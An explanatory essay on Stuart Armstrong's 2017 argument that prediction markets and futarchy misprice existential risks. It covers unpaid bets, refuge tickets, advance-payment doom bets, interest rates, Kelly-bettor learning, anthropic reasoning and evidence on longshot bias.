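# Armstrong's objection that prediction markets misprice existential risks

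## Futarchy, prediction markets and what Armstrong argued

In June 2017 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, argued that betting markets will misprice the risk of a catastrophe that could end civilisation. His main reason was that people who overestimate the risk slowly lose money in such markets, while almost nothing happens to those who underestimate it until the catastrophe occurs.

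The argument also matters for government, because the economist Robin Hanson has proposed using prediction markets to choose public policy, a system he calls futarchy. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If markets underprice these risks, a government that follows market prices will do too little to prevent them.

### From a bet to a policy

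In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a certain candidate wins an election trades at 30 cents. Someone who thinks the candidate has a 40% chance will buy, because they expect to get back 40 cents on average. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% will sell, because they receive 30 cents now and expect to pay out 20 cents on average. Buyers push the price up and sellers push it down until the two sides balance, so people read a price of 30 cents as a probability of 30%. This reading assumes that a dollar is worth as much to a trader if the event happens as if it does not, which is close enough to true for an election.

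*Futarchy*, Hanson's short manifesto for the idea, argues that market prices can be trusted because traders must stake money, and this is the argument Armstrong attacks. People who know they are ignorant stay out, and people who are ignorant without knowing it "eventually lose their money, and then shut up". Anyone who spots a bias in the price can earn money by trading against it. Hanson's evidence comes from questions that recur and are settled fairly soon. Racetrack odds improve on the predictions of racetrack experts, orange juice futures improve on government weather forecasts, and betting markets beat opinion polls on US elections and Hewlett Packard's own forecasts of its printer sales.

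Hanson uses conditional markets to turn forecasts into decisions. In a conditional market, the exchange cancels every trade and refunds the money unless a stated condition, such as the adoption of a policy, is met. Traders can therefore ignore the possibility that the condition fails, and the price is an estimate of what will happen if it holds. Under futarchy, elected representatives would set the goal by defining a measure of national welfare, to be calculated after the fact, and market prices would determine which policies to adopt. Speculators would trade on that measure in two markets, one conditional on adopting a proposal and the other on not adopting it. If the prices clearly showed higher expected welfare with the proposal than without it, the proposal would become law.

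An invented example shows how underestimating the risk of a catastrophe could lead the market to reject a useful safety rule. Suppose the welfare index is 100 in normal times and 0 after a catastrophe, and a contract pays one cent per point. A proposed laboratory safety rule would lower the normal index to 98 but cut the chance of a catastrophic accident from 4% to 1%. Traders who know these figures price the contract at 96 cents without the rule and about 97 cents (99% of 98) with it, so the rule passes. Now suppose nobody manipulates the market and the traders' only error is to believe the danger is a quarter of its real size, 1% without the rule and 0.25% with it. The prices become 99 cents without the rule and just under 98 with it, so the rule fails and the exchange refunds everyone who traded on the assumption that it would pass.

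Conditional prices also have a defect unrelated to catastrophes. *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* gives the example of a Tesla board that is deciding whether to fire Elon Musk and sets up one market on the share price if he goes and another on the share price if he stays. Suppose the board would fire him only after some piece of bad news. The price in the first market will then be low because a firing would imply bad news, even if the firing itself would help the company. Hanson calls this decision selection bias, which arises when information that comes out after traders set their prices influences the decision. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he writes that he has considered the problem since his 1999 article on decision markets, the origin of futarchy, and as the title suggests, he thinks it is minor. Armstrong's objection would stand even without this bias, because it concerns what traders believe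 about the catastrophe and whether anything will ever correct those beliefs.

### The post of June 2017

Armstrong (2017), in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, makes his argument in four paragraphs ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). He posted it on LessWrong, a discussion site, on 2 June and cross-posted it to the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a venue for technical work on AI alignment. Bensinger (2017), in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *June 2017 Newsletter*, highlighted three items from the forum, all on other subjects. Armstrong's job involved large questions about the far future, and FHI (2017), his institute's report for the same quarter, includes a paper he co-wrote on why an advanced civilisation might postpone its computing until the universe is colder. The post is a quick note with no model or data, and AI comes up only in the LessWrong comments. The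 word "futarchy" appears only in the title, so readers have to work out for themselves how a mispriced risk leads to a bad law.

Armstrong begins by arguing that a rational bettor on catastrophe makes money only if the catastrophe happens. He calls this the one big flaw in every clever scheme for making betting markets take existential risks into account. In the laboratory example, a trader who correctly estimates a 4% chance of an accident sells the contract without the rule at its market price of 99 cents. If the accident happens, she owes nothing and keeps the 99 cents. The other 96 times in 100, she must pay out 100 cents and loses a cent. Her average gain is 3 cents. Armstrong doesn't discuss the possibility of buying a catastrophe contract cheaply and reselling it when other people become more worried. But someone has to hold the contract at the end, and the holders as a group collect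 only if the event occurs.

Armstrong explicitly sets aside the familiar objection that a bet on the end of the world is pointless because no one will be around to collect, although the title of his post suggests it. He thinks this payout problem is real but partial, for several reasons. Hanson had already suggested trading tickets to disaster refuges, which would hold their value when money did not. Many existential catastrophes would leave survivors. Others would take time to kill everyone, as when a nuclear winter sets off one failure after another, and in the meantime winnings might still buy something. Markets would probably collapse after such an event, but Armstrong does not treat this as certain. He adds that one could put a price on efforts to make markets more resilient, then watch how the price of refuge tickets responds.

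Armstrong makes these concessions in principle and doesn't estimate how much of the payout problem they remove. He makes them only so he can turn to what he calls the main problem, that people are very irrational about existential risks and a market can do little to correct them.

This complaint combines a claim about people with a claim about markets. If people judge existential risks badly and the market fails to correct them, prices will be as bad as people's opinions, but they could be too high or too low. The argument for underestimation is that the market corrects the two errors unequally. Someone who overestimates the risk and bets accordingly can expect to lose money gradually until it is gone. Someone who underestimates it suffers nothing until the catastrophe arrives. Even then, Armstrong says, the underestimator suffers only in a few specific cases, namely if the shelters honour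 their tickets and the people without tickets fare worse than the people inside. The payout problem is no longer a reason for sensible people to refuse to bet here, but it does weaken the only penalty for underestimating the risk. This unequal correction is called the feedback problem below.

Armstrong does not consider how conditional markets affect his argument. Alarmists go broke in a quiet year only if their bets stand, and under futarchy bets stand only in the market whose condition comes true. Suppose alarmists drive the price in the market without the safety rule so low that the government adopts the rule. The exchange then cancels their trades in that market and returns their money. They were never shown to be wrong, and can do the same again next year. A commenter on another futarchy post that spring disliked the system because one rich person could block a policy by betting that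 it would end badly, then get a full refund because nobody ever tried it. Under futarchy, then, quiet years penalize pessimism only about the policies the government adopts, and pessimism about those it rejects can survive indefinitely. The market still fails to penalize people who underestimate the risk, but Armstrong's asymmetry fits an ordinary prediction market better than it fits futarchy, the system named in his title.

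He calls the situation "the ultimate Talebian about black swan", referring to Nassim Nicholas Taleb, the former trader whose book *The Black Swan* deals with rare, enormously consequential events that people fail to foresee. A standard example is a trader who sells insurance against a market crash, earns a steady income and appears skilled for years, then loses everything in a week. Armstrong argues that existential risks are worse than this, because huge market crashes are "far more common and understandable". Traders may live through several crashes, and young traders can study the ruin of older ones, but no one has a comparable record of civilisations to learn from.

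In the post's last paragraph, Armstrong suggests that it might be better to trade in near misses, since traders learn from events that happen repeatedly and that people survive. Examples include a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving nuclear powers, and the rate of nuclear or biotechnology accidents. In these markets, overly optimistic traders would lose money as regularly as overly pessimistic ones. Armstrong says he heard the idea somewhere but could not trace it.

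### The objection he set aside

Three days earlier, on 30 May, Abram Demski had published a LessWrong post called "Futarchy Fix", which makes the argument that Armstrong sets aside. Demski lists two ways a futarchy could fail the people it governs: a market that pays handsomely for rare events gives people a motive to cause them, and prediction markets seem unable to assign a probability to existential risk, since "you can't collect on bets after everyone's dead". Armstrong's post has nearly the same phrase in quotation marks and may be a reply to Demski's. But the quotation is inexact, Armstrong does not mention Demski, and the objection was old enough that he could have found it elsewhere.

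Of the two, Demski treats this point more carefully. He presents extinction as the extreme case of a general problem, which he credits to someone he calls Scott: markets misprice any event that changes the value of money. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening (odds of one to four), and money will buy half as much if it does. A trader who cares only about average purchasing power will pay about 11 cents for a $1 contract on the event. That price implies odds of one to eight, half the true odds, because money would lose half its value. For an ordinary recession or a bout of inflation, this error can be corrected without changing how people trade. A second market on the value of money conditional on the event gives the factor of a half, and the odds can then be doubled. With extinction the factor is zero, so the contract is worth nothing whether the chance is 1% or 50%, and no multiplication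 can recover the difference.

One commenter on Demski's post thought ordinary prices should reflect the risk. If everyone knew of a 10% chance of extinction on a given date, contracts to deliver perishable goods after that date should be priced 10% lower than contracts for earlier delivery. Prices for durable goods would change by an amount that depends on how fast the goods wear out. A difficulty much like Armstrong's then came up in the discussion. If the discount is missing, hardly anyone can get rich by noticing. If the disaster comes, a trader who foresaw it will at most have spent money a little more sensibly beforehand. Another comment in the thread described the Dow's behaviour around the Cuban missile crisis as not encouraging.

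Demski's own solution is to settle the bets before the catastrophe. He points out that markets already rely on slower, more trusted sources of knowledge. A bet on fundamental physics cannot be settled directly by the properties of a particle, so it has to be settled by something like a peer-reviewed article in a respected venue. Bets on doom could likewise be settled by the findings of a trusted body able to estimate the death toll from nuclear missiles, plagues, asteroids or AI. Traders would forecast what that body would conclude, and the winners would be paid before any catastrophe. Demski admits that such judging is hard. Private bettors could each pick a judge they trusted, but an authority would have to choose the judge for markets that decide policy.

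Demski's design would also partly address the feedback problem, although that was not its purpose. If a body of judges reported every year, traders who underestimated the risk would lose money as regularly as those who overestimated it, without waiting for a disaster. But the traders would be learning to predict the judges. If the judges share the general tendency to underestimate existential risks, the market will reproduce their error, and years without a disaster won't correct the judges any more than they corrected the traders.

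## What a bet is worth if the winner may never be paid

Armstrong called the payout problem real but partial. Its size depends on how much value money would keep after a catastrophe. In Demski's example, money lost half its value, and a short formula extends the example to any other loss.

Let p be the chance of the catastrophe, and let v be the value of a dollar afterwards relative to a dollar now. If nobody is left to pay or to spend, v is 0. If a trader has one chance in five of surviving, and money will then buy half as much, v is 0.1. Suppose she cares only about expected value (economists call such a trader risk-neutral) and would otherwise hold her money as cash. She considers paying x for a contract that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens. If it doesn't happen, she loses x. If it does, she has a dollar in place of the x she would have held, a gain of 1 − x, but only at the reduced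 value v. She breaks even when

pv(1 − x) = (1 − p)x

so the most she will pay is

x = pv / (pv + 1 − p)

For a 10% chance of catastrophe, the price is 10 cents if v is 1, about 1.1 cents if v is 0.1, and nothing if v is 0. Anyone who read the 1.1-cent price as a probability would mistake a one-in-ten danger for one in ninety. When v is 0, sellers keep the buyer's money in every future where money matters, so they will sell at any price above zero.

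The price can also overstate the danger. After a deep depression that leaves banks and courts working, people are poor and an extra dollar may be worth twice as much to them as before. With v at 2, the trader would pay 18 cents for the same 10% chance. The price also depends partly on who is trading, because v differs between traders. An Australian may expect her own country to keep functioning after a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere, and so have more use for the winnings than an American would, though they would be less useful to her if the exchange pays in US dollars.

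Hanson's full-length paper on futarchy, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2007), discusses thirty-three objections, including "You Can Not Pay Off Bets If Earth Is Destroyed". Hanson accepts this objection, writing that any betting market gives estimates conditional on the market surviving to pay its debts, so it cannot directly estimate how a policy would change the chance of an event that prevents payment. He also concedes, in an earlier footnote, that reading a price as a probability means assuming that v is 1. He would ignore the bias if it were small. Otherwise, he would include in a country's welfare measure the catastrophes that the country had risked and escaped, a remedy close to Armstrong's near misses.

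### Perfect forecasts and the wrong policy

In the laboratory example, futarchy rejected a good safety rule because traders underestimated the danger. The payout problem can produce the same result even when every trader knows the true risks.

Suppose welfare is measured from 0 to 1, with extinction counting as zero. Policy N would give a score of 0.80 if humanity survives, with a 5% risk of extinction, and policy Q would give 0.78 with a 1% risk. Q is better, because expected welfare is 0.772 under Q (99% of 0.78) and 0.760 under N (95% of 0.80). But the contracts pay only if humanity survives, so N has the higher price. It would still have the higher price if its extinction risk were 50%, although N is better than Q only if that risk is below about 3.5%.

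Armstrong was right that many catastrophes would leave someone to collect, but prices can still favour the wrong choice. Suppose the catastrophe reduces the welfare score to zero but leaves some people alive and an exchange that still pays. Traders would then give the bad outcome some weight, in proportion to v, the value of a dollar after the catastrophe. In this example, prices would favour Q, the right choice, only if that dollar were worth at least 61 cents.

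*Issues with Futarchy*, a critical review written during an internship at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, cites Hanson's point and concludes that futarchy would probably seriously undervalue existential risks. The review treats this as part of a wider problem with bets that take years to settle. A trader who finds a contract mispriced by 10% will correct it if the contract settles in a year. If it settles in twenty, she earns less than half a percent a year, so she will put her money elsewhere. Slow settlement alone could therefore allow a policy to pass that raised welfare for two decades and then wrecked the country, even if everyone survived to collect their winnings.

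Extinction also distorts the prices of contracts on other events, if those events make extinction more or less likely. A LessWrong post from 2025 illustrates this with a die. A contract pays $1 on a four, five or six, so it ought to cost 50 cents. Suppose that a roll of one means extinction. A trader can ignore that roll, because neither cash nor the contract would then be any use to her. Three of the other five faces win, so she will pay 60 cents. In general, traders will price a contract at P(event | survival), the probability of the event given that humanity survives until the contract settles. That price is too high for events that make extinction less likely and too low for events that make it more likely.

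The effect is small in current markets, because most contracts settle within a year or so and only extinction before settlement matters. The post supposes a 3% chance of extinction during 2025, falling to 0.2% if China invaded Taiwan, because a war would cut off the supply of advanced chips and delay dangerous AI. A contract that pays out if China invades should then cost 9.27 cents instead of 9. The correction would be much larger under futarchy, whose contracts depend on welfare decades ahead.

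Decision selection bias is a separate dispute. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson answers it by proposing to leave no time between the price and the decision for news to arrive.

### Tickets to a shelter

The refuge tickets that Armstrong mentioned are Hanson's best-known way around the payout problem. In the blog post *Refuge Markets*, he imagines a shelter in a mine, stocked with years of food and power, where forty hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs live at all times. It opens every six months for supplies and new residents. A refuge ticket gives its holder one of the amateur places for a stated period, and people could buy and sell tickets years in advance. Hanson admits that ticket sales would not cover the cost, so someone would have to subsidise the shelter for the sake of the information it produced and the improved odds of human survival.

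A ticket's price would also depend on interest rates, people's wealth and the local economy. To cancel these out, Hanson pairs each refuge with a resort that is equally spartan but offers little protection. His indicator of disaster is the number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket for the same date. In a later post, *Compare Refuge, Resort*, he suggests digging a refuge under a cheap hotel near an airport, and estimates that a $2 million shelter could keep 36 people for four years at less than $14,000 per person per year.

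Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 0.1% chance of disaster on the ticket's date, that a place in the shelter would then be worth 1,000 ordinary stays, and that the guards would honour one ticket in four. The chance of disaster then adds the value of a quarter of an ordinary stay to a refuge ticket, so the ratio is about 1.25. Nobody can work back from 1.25 to the chance of disaster without knowing the other two figures. But Hanson wants to compare policies, so he proposes conditional tickets, valid only if, say, a government has begun a geoengineering programme by a certain date. If the programme halves the danger and changes nothing else, the ratio falls to about 1.125, and policymakers can see that the programme helps.

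Critics doubted that anyone would honour the tickets. One commenter on *Refuge Markets* predicted that if the United States and Russia were about to break off relations, those in power would confiscate all the gold and refuge tickets. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson answers that useful prices require only a substantial chance that the guards will honour a ticket. A low chance weakens the price signal equally under every policy. The policy advice goes wrong only if that chance varies with the policy, and he asks which policies could plausibly change it.

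An emergency powers law that let the army requisition shelters would make tickets to them less valuable, so the ratio would fall and the law would appear to have made the country safer. Hanson's answer works well for geoengineering but badly for laws about who commands in a crisis, which a government worried about catastrophe would consider.

Another critic objected that a ticket is a claim on the world ending "plus a lot of other stuff", and that any estimate will be biased without a full set of assets to separate out the rest. The resort ticket removes some of that other stuff. To account for ticket holders who fail to arrive in time, Hanson would sell several tickets for each place, in order of priority, and add up their prices. He says he isn't sure how to correct for the number of shelter places in an area, or how to combine prices from many shelters.

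*More on Foreseeing Existential Risks* (2011), a post by a blogger designing his own variant of futarchy, raises the most damaging objection, pointing out that a refuge market measures only the disasters in which that refuge would save people. An underground bomb shelter is useless in a flood, so its tickets carry no information about floods. Building more kinds of shelter helps only with dangers that someone has already thought of. The post also considers settling bets in the last days, when people can see the end coming, and finds that this adds nothing, because only winners in the refuges would have time to spend their money, and tickets already cover the disasters that refuges survive.

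Traders can therefore use tickets to price catastrophes that some shelter would survive, including many that would destroy the value of money. In a catastrophe that also killed the people in the shelters, a ticket would be worth as little as a dollar. A policy that replaced survivable disasters with unsurvivable ones would even lower the ratio.

### Paying the pessimist first

Another solution is to give the person who expects doom their money up front. The economist Garett Jones suggested this in 2012, and *Betting on bad futures*, a LessWrong post, gives an example. Alice thinks the world will end within about a year and Bob doesn't. Bob gives Alice money today. If the world still exists when the year is up, she repays the money with interest and a penalty for being wrong.

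In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Caplan paid $100 at once. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that does not share human values has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Under the bet's terms, the world has not ended if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth.

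The probability implied by the bet's terms depends on the interest rate. At a real (after-inflation) rate of 2% a year, $200 due in thirteen years is worth about $155 today, so Yudkowsky breaks even on his $100 if he thinks there is a 35% chance that he will never have to repay. At a rate of zero, the break-even probability is 50%. At 5.5%, it is roughly zero, because $100 would double by 2030 anyway. Caplan described the bet as mainly a wager that real rates would stay below 5.5%.

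Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the odds, so the 35% should not be read as anyone's forecast. He had just lost two large bets and wanted Caplan's excellent betting record on the side of human survival.

A deeper problem is that a pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 2% should turn Caplan down, however likely he thinks doom is. If Yudkowsky borrowed $100 at that rate, he would owe about $129 in 2030 instead of $200, and if the world ended first he would have had the $100 either way. The economist Scott Sumner asked under Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan. Hanson had made a similar objection to an earlier scheme of Yudkowsky's, and in the comments on *Betting on bad futures* Yudkowsky said he should have conceded the point straight away.

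A loan also carries the risk that the borrower won't repay, and that risk is higher than usual here. If Alice really believes the world is about to end, she will spend everything, and Bob knows it. He could ask for collateral, but then she might as well sell it and skip the bet, unless it is something like a house that she can pledge and still live in. If a lender on Caplan's terms thought there was a 20% chance of default, his expected repayment would be $160, a return of 3.7% a year instead of 5.5%. An outsider who sees only the terms can't tell how much of the return compensates for the default risk and how much reflects a disagreement about whether the world will end.

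In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports that only one other person has accepted his terms. Greg Colbourn took $250 and will owe $500 after inflation at the start of 2030. The money doubles in under four years, a real return of about 19% a year or more, and at a 2% interest rate Colbourn breaks even only if he puts the chance of doom at about 46% or higher. Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, and thinks they would if they took their own view seriously. But they could take it seriously and still not borrow massively. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 50% has an even chance of having to live with the debt, and extra spending brings less enjoyment the more they have already spent.

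Advance payment solves the problem it was meant to solve, because the pessimist gets her money while she can still use it. But the price then reflects the cost of borrowing and the chance of default as well as the chance of doom. It may not even depend on how the world would end. Caplan said he would have offered the same odds on the world ending from any cause, because he couldn't collect in any of those cases.

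### Interest rates as a forecast of doom

If a bet on doom is a kind of loan, ordinary interest rates might already reflect how likely people think doom is. The payout formula assumed a trader who would otherwise hold cash. Extinction makes cash and the contract equally worthless, so her choice between them doesn't show how likely she thinks extinction is. Her choice between saving and spending might, because someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save.

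Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, develop this argument for AI. They start from a standard equation, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of the economy. ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't be alive to see it, and σ measures how much they want to keep their spending steady over time. If people expect extinction, ρ rises and they save less, so lenders become scarce and the interest rate rises. If they expect to be much richer, g rises and they also save less, because they will have plenty later.

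In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues gave an example with σ at 1 and ρ at 1%. Growth of 2% a year implies a real rate of 3%, and the 30% growth that some forecasters expect from advanced AI implies 31%. But the US 30-year real rate averaged only 0.7% over 2022. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. If markets were wrong, investors could profit as rates rose, well before any catastrophe.

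The argument works better for explosive growth than for extinction. A 10% risk of extinction spread evenly over thirty years is about 0.35% a year, so by the Ramsey rule it should raise the interest rate by about a third of a percentage point. Other causes move rates much further. The US 30-year real rate was below zero in March 2022, 1.6% at the end of that year, and around 3% by August 2026, close to an 18-year high (Robertson 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). The investors and analysts Robertson quotes attribute this to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments, to economic growth, and to central banks no longer buying bonds. With rates moving this much, a 10% risk of extinction could appear or disappear without anyone noticing.

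The direction of the effect is uncertain too. A high interest rate could mean that investors expect extinction or that they expect a boom. The prospect of a disaster that leaves survivors probably lowers rates, because people save more to prepare for it. Chow and colleagues found almost no direct evidence on interest rates and existential risk, and rely mainly on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy raised their life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the claim that people who expect to die sooner invest less in the future, but they don't show whether investors have any view about extinction.

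More recent evidence on bonds is hard to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, including those on inflation-linked bonds, fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about the pace of AI progress, judging by a crowdsourced forecast. Under the Ramsey rule, yields should rise when investors become more confident of a boom or more afraid of extinction. Investors may have expected less growth, worried less about extinction, or become less certain about the future and saved more as a precaution. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a blog post based on its author's work with Howard Kung and James Paron, argues instead that yields on ordinary Treasury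 bonds should fall on good AI news, because holders of government debt stand to gain from higher productivity.

Futarchy has to compare laws, so it would need something more specific than a national interest rate. An exchange could sell bonds and cancel the sales unless a particular law passed, much as with Hanson's conditional tickets. But a law that reduced the risk of extinction might well slow growth too. Both effects would lower the interest rate, so a law that reduced the risk could produce the same yield as one that only slowed growth.

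## Why quiet years punish only those who overestimate the risk

Even if winners always got their money in time to spend it, Armstrong's main argument would still need an answer, because it concerns how traders gain and lose money during the long wait for a catastrophe. Armstrong gave no model of these gains and losses. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) provides one that fits, although it is about prediction markets in general.

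### Two traders and fifty quiet years

A Kelly bettor stakes the share of her wealth that maximises its expected long-run growth, given what she believes. She bets more when the price is further from her own estimate, and never bets everything unless she is certain. If every trader bets this way, the price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. When a bet settles, a trader who believed the probability was p_i, and who faced a price of p_m, has her old wealth multiplied by

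p_i / p_m if the event happens, or

(1 − p_i) / (1 − p_m) if it does not.

This is Bayes' law, the rule for revising probabilities using evidence, with wealth in place of probability. The market price weights each trader's belief by her wealth, and wealth shifts towards whoever predicted better, so the price adjusts to the evidence even if no trader changes her mind. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders with fixed, randomly chosen beliefs who bet repeatedly on an event with a 50% chance, and over 150 rounds the price stayed very close to the observed frequency.

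Traders have much less evidence for judging the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose Nora and Tom start equally rich and bet every year on whether a catastrophe will happen that year. Nora believes the chance is 2% and Tom believes it is 0.2%, so the price is 1.1%. Each year without a catastrophe, Nora loses about 0.9% of her money to Tom. After 50 such years, she holds about 29% of the wealth and the price is about 0.72%. But even if Nora was right, there was a 36% chance of 50 quiet years in a row.

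If the catastrophe then happens and the exchange pays out, Nora's share jumps to about 80%, and Tom loses 72% of his money in a day. This correction never happens if the catastrophe ends the market.

Armstrong wrote that people who overestimate the risk can expect to lose all their money gradually, and in this model they lose it very slowly. After 50 quiet years Nora still has 57% of what she started with, and it would take about 250 to reduce her to 1% of the total. If the true annual risk were 2%, the chance of a run that long would be about 0.6%, so her estimate would probably have been too high. A less careful pessimist, who staked 2% of her original fortune every year, would be broke after 50 quiet years.

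### Catastrophes that leave a market behind

When the catastrophe is survivable and the exchange pays out, the market price becomes more accurate, though slowly. If Nora is right, a century contains two catastrophes on average, and a century with exactly two would leave her with 94% of the money and the price at 1.9%. Even if she is right, there is a 13% chance of a century with none, which would leave her with 14% of the money.

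Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly the market can do. They score each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Over any sequence of events, even one chosen to make the market do badly, the market's total penalty exceeds that of any given trader by at most ln(1/w), where w is the share of the wealth that trader started with. For Nora or Tom, that limit is ln 2, the penalty for forecasting a single coin toss at 50%. Correct learning about a rare event also produces slow losses and rare, sudden ones, so Armstrong's contrast between the two doesn't by itself make prices too low.

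However, the guarantee is only relative to the traders who take part. If the true risk is 5% a year and no trader believes it is above 2%, the price will stay below 2% no matter how many catastrophes occur, until someone raises their estimate.

A market on a terminal catastrophe can still be running only if every year so far has been quiet. After 50 quiet years, the price is 0.72% whether the true risk is 2% or 0.2%, because the true risk affects only the chance that the market is still there. As long as traders keep their opinions, the price can fall from where it started but cannot rise. Quiet years therefore move the price closer to the true risk if traders began by overestimating the danger, and further from it if they began by underestimating it.

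### Whether survival is evidence of safety

Whether the falling price is a mistake depends on a dispute in philosophy. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people who estimate risks from the historical record will systematically underestimate the ones that destroy observers, because nobody is around to record the worst cases. In their example, a supervolcano erupts in half of all periods, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. The survivors will find eruptions in only about one past period in eleven, so if they take that as the true rate, their estimate will be too low by a factor of 5.5. A LessWrong post, *We live in the luckiest timeline*, goes further and concludes that survival is basically no evidence about existential risk.

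Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, answers that this leaves out half the evidence. Humanity would have had about one chance in 156,000 of lasting twenty periods if eruptions came every other period, but about an 18% chance if they came every eleventh. The long survival is evidence of a low rate, the survivors' distorted record is evidence of a higher one, and the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a good estimate. This is because, for a given number of eruptions, humanity's chance of surviving them all doesn't depend on the underlying rate, and survival therefore adds no information about the rate beyond the count.

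Thomas also considers the case where every eruption is fatal, which is the terminal case for a market. He compares it to watching a coin land tails 1,000 times. You should become confident that the chance of heads is close to zero, even though heads would have killed you. A Martian watching Earth from a safe distance would see the same quiet record and draw the same conclusion.

Armstrong came to agree. In *Anthropics made easy?*, he writes that surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous, since survival was more likely if the danger was low. He says he had realised this only a few months before, and that five of the seven people he asked at or around an effective altruism conference got it wrong. He later marked the rest of the post, a general theory of such reasoning, as obsolete, but not this part. Another post, *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, gives the example of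 a cold war that is equally likely beforehand to carry a 99% or a 10% chance of extinction. After survival, the 10% figure is 90 times as likely as the 99% figure. Both main theories of how to reason from one's own existence give that answer, though they disagree about many other puzzles.

The critics' argument looks stronger. If they are right, a careful person who began with equal trust in Nora and Tom should, like the market, give Nora's view only a 29% chance after 50 quiet years, so the market has not misread the evidence. How far the estimate should fall depends on how unsure people were to begin with. *Datasets that change the odds you exist* (Dynomight, 2024) starts from a 1% annual chance of nuclear war in 1962 and updates on the 62 years without one. Someone almost certain of the 1% should lower it only to 0.986%, while someone who thought the figure could be anything up to about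 5% should lower it to 0.637%. Disagreement among traders has the same effect on a market price. If they all believed 1%, nobody would bet and the price would stay at 1%.

Armstrong must therefore also assume that traders' estimates of the risk, weighted by their money, were too low at the start. If so, the feedback problem is serious, because only the catastrophe itself would raise those estimates.

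### Why anyone would start too low

A commenter under Armstrong's post asked why he called it irrational to underestimate existential risk if doing so makes money. Armstrong replied that overestimating and underestimating are both irrational, but only overestimating gets feedback before it is too late. He expected people to underestimate the risk because they follow the crowd, learn best from immediate feedback, and are generally incompetent with improbable, high-impact events. The first two are good reasons to expect complacency after a long quiet period, but the third could produce an error in either direction.

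Another comment asked whether to distinguish between making an estimate and betting on it. The distinction matters because Tom might privately agree with Nora about the 2% and still sell at 1.1 cents, since he doesn't expect anyone to collect. The payout problem can therefore hold a price down without anyone being irrational.

Risk aversion might also hold the price down. A commenter pointed out that someone who bets heavily on existential risk can hope for only one large, improbable payout, and each extra dollar is worth less when the payout is large. So the pessimists will bet small amounts, while the people on the other side can spread their money over many safe-looking bets and win most of them. In the model, a trader who stakes only a fraction of the Kelly amount affects the price as if she had only that fraction of her money. If Nora stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount, the opening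 price is 0.56% instead of 1.1%.

But caution can also raise the price. In the first year Nora stakes 0.9% of her wealth, while Tom has to stake 82% of his to win that sum. If Tom is the one who stakes only a quarter of the Kelly amount, the price opens at 1.64%. The commenter's sellers avoid Tom's position by diversifying, which works if the catastrophes are unrelated. It works even better if the sellers never expect to pay, so risk aversion is most likely to lower prices for catastrophes that nobody survives.

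### Selling before the end

Armstrong's opening premise, that a rational bettor on catastrophe makes money only if it happens, is too strong if traders can resell their bets. In an online discussion of interest rates and extinction, one participant compared the pessimist to an investor who knows that Google will pay a giant dividend in 2030. If other people find out early, the share price rises and she can sell at a profit; otherwise, she collects the dividend. Someone who expects the world to end in 2030 can likewise bet on rising interest rates, and either profits when others come to agree or gets a cheap loan that she never repays.

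Only the first half of the comparison fully holds for Nora's contract. If she buys at 1.1 cents and a frightening report moves the price to 2, she can sell and nearly double her money. Tom, who sold at 1.1 cents, would have to pay 2 to get out of his position. So people who underestimate a risk can lose money in a quiet year, provided that evidence of the danger appears before the disaster.

This is real feedback, but it rewards Nora for predicting what other traders will think. If they are as stubborn as Armstrong supposes, the price won't rise, her contract will expire, and she will have to buy another one next year. If they panic over something harmless, she will make money for the wrong reason.

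### Evidence that long shots cost too much

In ordinary prediction markets, people seem to pay too much for contracts on unlikely events, a pattern economists call the favourite–longshot bias. This is the opposite of what Armstrong predicts. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) examined more than 300,000 prices on Kalshi, a US exchange, and found that buyers of contracts costing less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. Ignoring fees, a 60% loss means a 5-cent contract wins about one time in fifty, when its price implies one in twenty.

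The evidence from Polymarket, a larger exchange, is less clear. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) uses records of 588 million trades. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar overall, though the margin of error includes zero. They lost 6.3 cents per dollar when each contract counted equally, but gained 4.1 cents when related contracts were grouped by event and each event counted equally.

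Where the bias exists, it is awkward for Armstrong's argument, because these contracts settle often and so give buyers the feedback that he says should correct them or drive them out. On Polymarket, the losses appear among traders at every level of experience. The 10% of accounts that had most favored long shots in the past made 26.6% of the following month's low-price purchases, and their returns were about as poor as everyone else's.

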